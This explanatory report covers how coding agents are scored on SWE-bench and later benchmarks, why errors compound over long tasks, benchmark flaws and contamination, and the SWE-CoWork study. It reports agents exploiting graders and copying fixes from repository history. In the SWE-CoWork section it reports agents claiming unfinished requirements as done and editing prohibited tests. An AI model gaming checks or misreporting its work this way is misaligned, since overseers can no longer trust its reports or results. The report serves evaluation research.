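# How often frontier AI agents complete realistic software-engineering tasks, and why errors compound over long tasks

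## How coding agents are scored, and how errors multiply over steps

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands until the model ends the run. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the text the model receives and limits time and spending. Programmers give these agents bug reports and feature requests, and researchers measure the agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic checks.

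Scores depend heavily on how much work a task involves. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of mostly short repairs, language models went from 40% to more than 80% in a year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which tested nine models on chains of five to fifteen dependent requests, the strongest model completed 18.5% of its attempts. The usual explanation is that a small chance of error at each step compounds into a large chance of failure over many steps. How well that explanation fits depends on what counts as a step and as success.

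### From ticket to submitted change

Suppose a user of an invoicing program files a ticket saying that the exported spreadsheet leaves out the last invoice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request like this. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the ticket. The model answers with either a tool call or a closing message. If it calls a tool, for example to search for the word "export", the harness runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In later responses, the model might open the file, correct a loop that ends one row early and run the project's existing tests. If a test fails, the model can try another edit. The agent loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a report that the export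 now works. The changed code is the submission, and nothing in the agent loop guarantees that the report is true.

A turn is one model response together with the tool calls it makes, though terms vary a good deal between authors. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's closing message, which may include hundreds of tool calls. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take over code that an earlier agent left behind, counts "agent steps". The median earlier run took 134 steps on tasks from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks, and 24 on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

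A stage is much larger. It is one complete request in a chain of dependent requests on the same codebase. Zeng and colleagues call this a step and allow two to four hours for each. *FeatureArc* (2026) uses "stage" for the successive extensions of one feature. In *ChainSWE* (2026), every request is a repair, and the unit is a bug. This report reserves "step" for calculating how errors multiply, where it means any piece of work that either succeeds or fails.

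An agent's estimated chance of finishing a task without error depends on whether its steps are counted as turns or as stages. At 99% accuracy per step, it would get through 134 turns without an error about 26% of the time, but through ten stages 90% of the time. Counting turns also makes the reasoning partly circular, because errors that are supposed to result from a run's length can also add to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

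### Grading with hidden tests

The standard way to grade a run comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) with the change that the project's developers made in response. That change came with tests and serves as the reference solution. *SWE-bench* includes only problems in which at least one test failed before the developers' change and passed after it.

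A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' change and passes after it, so it checks the newly requested behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the change, so it checks that existing behaviour still works. The median problem has 51 pass-to-pass tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the fail-to-pass test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. The agent sees the issue and the code but never the tests, and its change counts as a solution only if every test of both types passes. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor, uses the same criteria and calls the share of tasks solved the resolve rate.

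Tests can reject valid solutions as well as accept wrong ones. In one SWE-bench problem, the issue described a scikit-learn function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with particular wording, which the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The screening was deliberately strict, using the harshest of three annotators' verdicts. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that passed this screening, but OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on them because, according to its article *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training.

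Incorrect code can also pass the tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files included in the developers' own change. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on changes from three tools that the benchmark had counted as solved, and an average of 7.8% of the changes failed.

### Four scores from the same nine runs

An invented example shows how much the common scores can differ. An agent attempts three tickets for the invoicing program, three times each. Every ticket has ten tests, four fail-to-pass and six pass-to-pass. The table shows how many pass.

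| Ticket | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing invoice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter invoices by date | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Round foreign currencies | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The partial score, the share of tests passed, is 84 of 90, or 93%. The full-task success rate, the share of attempts in which every test passed, is four of nine, or 44%. A reader who saw only the partial score would think much better of the agent. The partial score is also high because an agent that submitted the code unchanged would still pass the six pass-to-pass tests on every ticket and score 60%. *SWE-Residual* adds this caution to its own pass rates, since some of its tests pass before anyone has done any work.

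Repeated attempts give two more measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@3 here is two tickets of three, or 67%. All-k success, often written pass^k, is the share it solves in all k attempts, here one ticket of three. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because an agent that handles customers' refund requests needs to get them right every time. Pass@k is suitable when something, usually a test, can identify a successful attempt.

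Researchers often run more than k attempts per task and average over all the ways of choosing k of them. With m attempts and c successes, pass@k is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and all-k success is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The date filter, with one success in three attempts, has a pass@2 of 1 − 1/3, or 67%, because two of the three possible pairs contain the successful attempt.

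Even the plain success rate varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance.

### The product rule

If a task has n necessary steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p again, so by the product rule the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

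Often the more useful question runs the other way: how long a task can the agent finish with a chosen probability s? Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from assumptions that it likens to those in a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". When s is one half, n is the task length that the agent completes half the time. It is related to the time horizons that the evaluator METR measures in hours of human work.

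| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, as in the last two rows, is a gain of less than one point, but it cuts the error rate tenfold and makes the task that the agent can finish half the time ten times longer. This is because ln(p) is very nearly −(1 − p) when errors are rare, so the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. An extra tenth of a point of accuracy adds less than a tenth of a step at 90% and almost eight steps at 99%. Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's pessimistic arithmetic to argue for optimism, because progress that seems to be flattening on short tests can still produce large gains on long tasks.

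Tasks must be much shorter if an agent is to complete them more reliably. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each step completes a 69-step task about 50% of the time and a 22-step task about 80% of the time.

### What the rule takes for granted

Wang and colleagues call p^n "only a baseline", and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats it as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. The formula assumes that every step is necessary, the error rate is constant, the steps are independent, and no error is repaired. The cases below test these assumptions one by one.

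Many turns in a real run don't have to go right for the task to succeed. An agent that opens the wrong file, sees that it is irrelevant and opens another loses a few seconds. If half the turns are like this, the n in the formula is half the number of turns, and using the full count predicts too many failures.

A constant error rate means a constant hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far. In practice, the error rate may rise as the prompt grows longer and the code more tangled, or fall as the agent becomes more familiar with the code. If it climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 steps, the chance of a run without errors is about 22%, compared with 37% if it stays at 1%.

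If errors were independent, an error at one step would not change the chance of an error at the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in written reasoning that had to keep track of a changing state, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. Such clustering slightly raises the share of error-free runs, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. With these two rates, about 53% of twenty-step runs would be free of error, against 51% if errors of the same average frequency fell at random. But clustering makes it harder for an agent to recover once it has made an error. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They add that hard tasks may partly explain such gaps, because failed edits are more common where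 editing is difficult.

Repair is probably where the rule departs furthest from programming as people practise it, since running the code and fixing what breaks is most of the job. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the formula to cover it. Suppose a check flags a share c of errors and the agent fixes a share r of those. Suppose also that the check wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and that "correcting" them breaks a share b. The success rate per step becomes

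p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

If p is 95%, a check that leads the agent to repair half of all errors and never gives a false alarm raises p′ to 97.5%, and success over twenty steps from 36% to 60%. If the check also gave false alarms that led the agent to break one in 38 correct steps, the gain would disappear.

Agents often have the evidence they need to repair an error but do not use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions rather than code. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair errors and go on to succeed.

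### Averages over easy and hard tasks

Even if all four assumptions held for every task, the product rule could still fail for a benchmark's average. Suppose half the tasks have a per-step success rate of 99% and the other half 90%. Over 20 steps, the agent finishes 82% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. Applying the product rule to the average per-step rate of 94.5% gives only 32% (0.945^20). The gap widens with length. At 100 steps, the agent still finishes 18% of the tasks, nearly all of them easy, while the calculation from the average rate gives about 0.35%.

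When runs are pooled, the same mixture makes the agent appear to improve as it works, even though its error rate on each task stays constant. The average error rate is 5.5% at the first step. After twenty steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and easy ones make up 87% of those remaining, so the average error rate at the next step is 2.2%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, as repeated attempts show. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% at least once in five. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% at least once, because it could nearly always solve some tasks and hardly ever solve many others. Anthropic's illustration that a 75% success rate gives about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts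 is therefore right for a single task but can be far too low for a whole collection.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the product rule on workflows in which agents send dependent requests to simulated web services. It measured 19 models on single subtasks and on chains built from the same subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the rule predicts a 35% pass rate on chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. That comparison uses an average pass rate, so the mixture effect could explain some of the gap, and it covers only eleven simulated worlds. A more careful analysis estimated the rates separately for each model and world, left out two families of suspect tasks and pooled the rest. The rule's predictions matched the results almost exactly for chains of two, but for chains of twenty it predicted 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%.

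Part of the remaining difference comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so some mistakes along the way don't affect the score. The other likely cause is that a model that handles the early requests in a given world tends to handle the later ones too. Failures also clustered by world. Of the 219 failed runs on these longest chains, 169 brought the simulated system to the correct final state but then gave an answer that the grader rejected, for instance for a wrong value or a missing field. Two of the worlds accounted for 167 of those 169 runs.

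## SWE-bench and its successors: how success rates rose and why new tests score lower

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that the best model they had tried on SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its 2,294 problems. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Verified is somewhat easier because OpenAI built it in August 2024 from 500 problems that reviewers considered fair, but that explains little of the increase.

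Scores start much lower on most of the benchmarks released in 2026. On three of them, the best published results are 12.5%, 39.1% and under 30%. Their tasks are far larger, so errors compounding over more steps may explain some of the drop. But the new benchmarks also differ from SWE-bench in how changes are graded and how tasks were chosen, and the high scores on the older benchmarks have problems too.

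### Turning a merged fix into a task

Developers usually propose a change to open-source software as a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reviews it, often asks for revisions, and eventually merges it into the main code. SWE-bench turns these old pull requests into tasks, including one from the mathematics library SymPy.

A user reported that a SymPy function missed a solution. The function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. With n = 5, p = 17 and a = 17², it failed to return zero, which is a solution. A developer fixed this and wrote tests, and the project merged the change. To turn this into a task, the benchmark uses the code from just before the merge, with the user's report as the task description and the developer's tests as the hidden tests. Nobody has to write tests or a solution specially for the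 benchmark, so the method can produce thousands of tasks.

Developers write pull requests for their colleagues, not for use in a benchmark. This pull request fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the report about the missing solution. Models often fixed exactly what the report described and failed the tests for the other two issues.

### The February audit of Verified

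OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the SymPy case as part of an audit. The best scores on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these problems (59.4%).

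In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to make diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the developer chose. If an agent gives the function a different name, the import fails and no tests run, even if its code solves the problem. A further 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't request, as in the SymPy task, and another 5.1% had other faults.

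OpenAI audited only the problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are naturally more common, so the 59.4% does not describe Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and some of the 362 unaudited problems may also be flawed.

Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on Verified, failing only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI describes those 82 as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. If all of them were impossible, no score could exceed 83.6%. Either a good guess at what the developers did is often enough to pass, or the model had some knowledge of the answers.

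There is direct evidence that models have memorized parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model implemented it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task over 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

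This kind of exposure, usually called contamination, is hard to avoid when both the projects and the benchmark are public. It can also help a model pass a faulty test. A model that has never seen pylint's later code has little reason to choose the name `get_annotation` and may fail the test that requires it, while a model that has seen the code may remember the name and pass. OpenAI showed that models remembered particular tasks, but this isn't enough to calculate how much of the rise from 2% to 95% came from memory.

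Small score differences on Verified were never very informative. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that developers often left out tasks that would not run on their systems. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

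### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and then withdrawn

OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale Labs had released in September 2025. Its tasks are still mined from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project), but people did more of the work to prepare them. Engineers built the environment for each project, and experts rewrote the notes around each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements. The solutions are also larger, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

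To limit contamination, Scale Labs drew the public tasks from projects with licences that might discourage companies from training on the code. It also bought access to private code from startups, which supplied 276 of the 1,865 tasks. GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, when most leading models scored above 70% on Verified. In a comparison of public and private tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Scale Labs considers the private scores a truer measure of how models handle unfamiliar code. That may be right, but the startups' code could also be harder to work on.

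Scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.6% for GPT-5.5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.3% for Claude Fable 5.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time of Pro's public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code, supervised by a researcher, reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, also reviewed them and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

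Most of the defects lower scores. Tests that are too strict reject working code, as in the pylint case. Descriptions that omit a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour lead a capable agent to build something the tests reject. Tests with low coverage raise scores, because they check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete version passes. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between them.

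By the engineers' count, that leaves 24.7% of tasks that should lower scores. If all of these were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%. So, as with Verified, either models can pass some of the "broken" tasks or they can find the answers somewhere.

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could sometimes find the answers in their own working folder. Programmers keep a project's history alongside its code, and a copy of that history can include changes made after the version in the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the history. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the Center for AI Safety's own version of the benchmark, which hides the history and blocks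 access to GitHub, where the projects are hosted.

Nobody has worked out the net effect of these problems on scores. The audits count defective tasks, most of which make agents look worse than they are, but they don't measure how many points a model gains from memory or copying. A published score on either benchmark could therefore be too high or too low.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

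A change can pass fair and thorough tests and still be refused by a project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR asked them to review as they normally would but, as a concession to the agents, not to hold missing tests against a change.

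Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with mergeable changes for 34% of issues would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on a little under 60% of issues and produced a mergeable change for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Using the adjusted figure, maintainers would reject somewhat more than 40% of the changes that pass the tests. METR describes this share as "roughly half".

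Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed every test without properly fixing the issue. Newer models tended to fail for milder reasons. Changes by Claude 4 Opus were not accepted much more often than those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

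Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes about as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the old human changes and approved them for that reason, the true baseline is lower and the adjusted gap is smaller than 24 points. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human changes had already been reviewed and revised, while each agent submitted once and got no feedback. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

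METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI examined the tests, and only for problems that o3 often failed, whereas METR examined finished changes. A change can be wrong for its own reasons even when its test is unfair. METR's sample is also small, and its result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

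### New benchmarks in 2026

Several groups responded to these problems by building tasks differently. In each benchmark below, the agent gets one request and one final grade, unlike in the chained benchmarks, where each request builds on the last.

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove a feature from a working Python project, and the agent has to write it again. To decide what to remove, they run the project's tests, trace which functions each test uses, and delete the functions that only the chosen feature needs. The task description gives the exact names and inputs that the tests expect, which avoids the pylint problem. In a harder version, the agent builds the feature from scratch.

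*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one release of a real project and asks it to implement everything new in the next release, divided into a median of five targets. The median upgrade changes 3,700 lines in 51 files, and the agent has two hours. By the paper's figures, a typical reference solution is about 33 lines in SWE-bench Verified, 107 in SWE-Bench Pro and 790 in FeatureBench.

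Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 whole software projects in *SWE-Marathon*, such as a C compiler written in Rust and a working copy of the chat program Slack. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. Thirteen combinations of model and harness each attempted every task five times, using an average of 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per attempt. In 13.8% of the runs, agents tried to get around the intended work by exploiting the environment or the grader.

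Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark on a similar scale, with 34 tasks and up to 20 hours for each. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language and training a weather-forecasting model. The main result is a partial score, averaged over five attempts.

FrontierCode addresses METR's question of whether a maintainer would merge the result. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, explain that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers marked some requirements as blockers, and an attempt that misses any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the weighted criteria it meets.

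One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical for now, so a test that compared the program's output would have passed this code. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, and the maintainer counted this as a blocker.

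DeepSWE consists of 113 new changes to 91 projects. The requests and graders were written for the benchmark, so no project's history contains the solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer benchmark, quotes DeepSWE's leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Date of result | One task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureBench | February 2026 | Rewrite a removed feature, about 790 lines | GPT-5.1-Codex, 12.5% |
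| RoadmapBench | May 2026 | Build the next release, median 3,700 lines | Claude Opus 4.7, 39.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | June 2026 | A project of 40 to 400 expert hours | Best of 13 configurations, under 30% |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | June 2026 | A maintainer's request, usually a smaller change than in DeepSWE | Claude Fable 5, 29.3% (weighted score) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | September 2026 | A project with a limit of 20 hours | Partial scores, averaged over five attempts |
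| DeepSWE v1.1 | November 2026 | A new change to an existing project | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two others, 71.4% to 72.3% |

The scores in the table also depend on when the models were tested. The experiments for the first three benchmarks predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which share first place on DeepSWE. FeatureBench's 12.5% is a score for models from 2025.

Size alone does not explain the low scores. Scale Labs found that success on SWE-Bench Pro falls as solutions get longer and touch more files, but models do worse on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE, even though FrontierCode's solutions are smaller. Lines of code also can't serve as the steps in the product rule. The systems that Xu and colleagues tested score over 80% on Verified, where repairs are 33 lines long. A 3,700-line upgrade is about 112 times as long, so if every 33 lines had an 80% chance of success, the chance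 of finishing the upgrade would be less than one in a billion, yet the best model finished 39.1% of the upgrades.

RoadmapBench's targets are a more sensible unit, but the rule still predicts too many failures. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 69.2%. If a typical upgrade had five targets and each succeeded independently at that rate, the model would finish about 16% of the upgrades. GPT-5.4 had a partial score of 49.7%, so the same calculation predicts that it would finish 3%, but it finished 29.6%. These predictions are rough, since the targets carry different weights and each task has 3 to 12 of them, but the error is in the same direction as on APIFlow-Bench. Successes cluster in certain upgrades, at least partly because some upgrades are easier. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 64.3% of those in user interfaces and rendering and 30.6% of those in machine learning and data.

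Four models complete more than 70% of the tasks in DeepSWE, which require changes that nobody had made before. This suggests that the high scores on Verified are not mostly due to contamination, because models that relied on memorized solutions should do badly on new changes.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

A benchmark that every model passes can't rank them, so builders look for tasks that are hard for the models available at the time. Zhou and colleagues kept only features that required more than 100 lines of new code and had at least ten test points, to challenge the best agents. Xu and colleagues accepted an upgrade only if stronger and weaker models scored differently on it. Desai and colleagues included difficulty in their criteria and tested candidate tasks on leading agents. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks for difficulty against current models.

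FrontierCode shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. Cognition reports results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. Because each set contains the next, these results imply scores of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Imagine 100 candidate tasks and two equally good models, each of which reliably solves 60. Both solve the same 45 tasks, each solves another 15 that the other can't, and neither solves the remaining 25. If the benchmark's builders keep only the 40 tasks that the first model failed, that model scores zero and the second scores 37.5%. If the second model came out a few months later, the difference would look like rapid progress.

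A search for tasks that models fail will also turn up broken tasks. In its first audit, OpenAI started with problems that o3 kept failing and found that most were defective. Some of the newer teams guard against this. Xu and colleagues had agents of three ability levels attempt every task, traced each failure to the task or the model, and repaired the tasks at fault. Desai and colleagues checked that their own solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also had an agent look for ways to cheat.

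Scores on tasks picked this way can go out of date quickly. When Cognition published FrontierCode on 8 June 2026, the top score on the 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%. A day later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3%. Training on the benchmark is unlikely to explain the increase, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Cognition had identified the hardest tasks before Claude Fable 5 was available, and many of them were evidently easier for the new model.

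Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0 of FrontierCode, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Artificial Analysis, in its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, uses 132 tasks from the new version and gives every attempt that clears the blockers a score between 70% and 100%. An average score of 35% could therefore mean that anywhere from 35% to 50% of attempts passed, so comparing it with a resolve rate would be a mistake.

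DeepSWE may soon stop being useful for ranking the leading models. Its top four models score within 0.9 points of each other, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 points or more.

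## SWE-CoWork: most tests pass, but few assignments are finished

The product rule assumes that a task succeeds only if every part of it does. This is true by definition on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026 that counts an assignment as finished only if every test passes. The two best models pass about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but finish fewer than 8% of the assignments.

SWE-CoWork also omits the description of what to build that SWE-bench and its successors provide, so the agent has to work out the requirements from colleagues and company records. Two of the models finished no more assignments when they were given all the requirements, which suggests that poor communication does not explain the low completion rate.

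### Joining a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real software projects, covering 11 programming languages. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only some of the requirements. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the agent starts with a handoff text of just over 200 words. It can also read a project board, documents, chat logs and old change proposals. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that the agent needs. It has eight hours to collect them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handoff note. The reference solution adds, on average, just under 3,000 lines across 60 files.

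Antipov (2026) explains in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* that some documents describe solutions the team rejected long ago and others contradict the developers' chats. Colleagues may know only part of an answer, send the agent to someone else or put off replying.

Suppose the handoff text asks for credit notes in an invoicing program. An old card on the project board gives credit notes the same numbering as invoices, but the team later decided in a chat to number them separately. Only the accountant knows the format, and she promises to look it up after lunch. An agent that follows the card, or never goes back to the accountant, can write working code and still fail the assignment.

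An assignment counts as finished only if private tests show that the agent has met all the requirements and broken nothing that worked before.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models finished more than one assignment. Some of them rarely messaged colleagues for information. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, averaged less than one message per assignment and obtained just under 2% of the requirements that colleagues held.

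The size of the assignments doesn't explain the low completion rates. The upgrades in RoadmapBench are about as large, and Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than the two top models on SWE-CoWork, finished 39.1% of them.

### Where requirements get lost

The researchers traced individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's runs. On average, 93% of the model's first questions about a card went to the colleague responsible for it. But that figure excludes any cards it didn't ask about, and the model obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

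The model lost some of the rest by not returning to postponed conversations. Colleagues asked it 450 times to wait, and in 153 cases (34%) it never raised the matter again. Antipov notes that it still had several hours left to do so.

Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% traced back to the implementation stage, after the model had already identified the requirement. In 49 runs, the model stopped before finishing the assignment. In one project, it reported that the work was finished even though its own notes listed eight unresolved items.

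In their handoff notes, the agents reported many of these failures as completed work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A colleague reading a note that listed eight completed requirements could expect two or three to be wrong, with nothing to indicate which. Existing tests were a safeguard that might have helped, but in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to them, the agents changed or deleted test code anyway.

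This analysis covers one model. GPT-6 Astra classified the behaviour in the runs, so the causes assigned to the failures depend on its classifications, though the test results don't. Cornelißen adds that the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory.

### The same assignments with all the requirements

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete list of requirements at the start to measure how much having to search for them hurt performance. Both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests, which took GPT-6 Astra to just under 79%, but neither finished any more assignments than before.

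GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests in the original set-up and about 21% with the full list, so missing information accounts for roughly 43% of its failures and other causes account for the rest. Tracing Claude Opus 5.5's requirements gave almost the same split, with 56% of the failures in implementation. The close match may be luck, since the models and methods differ, but in both cases somewhat more of the failures came from writing the code than from finding out what to write.

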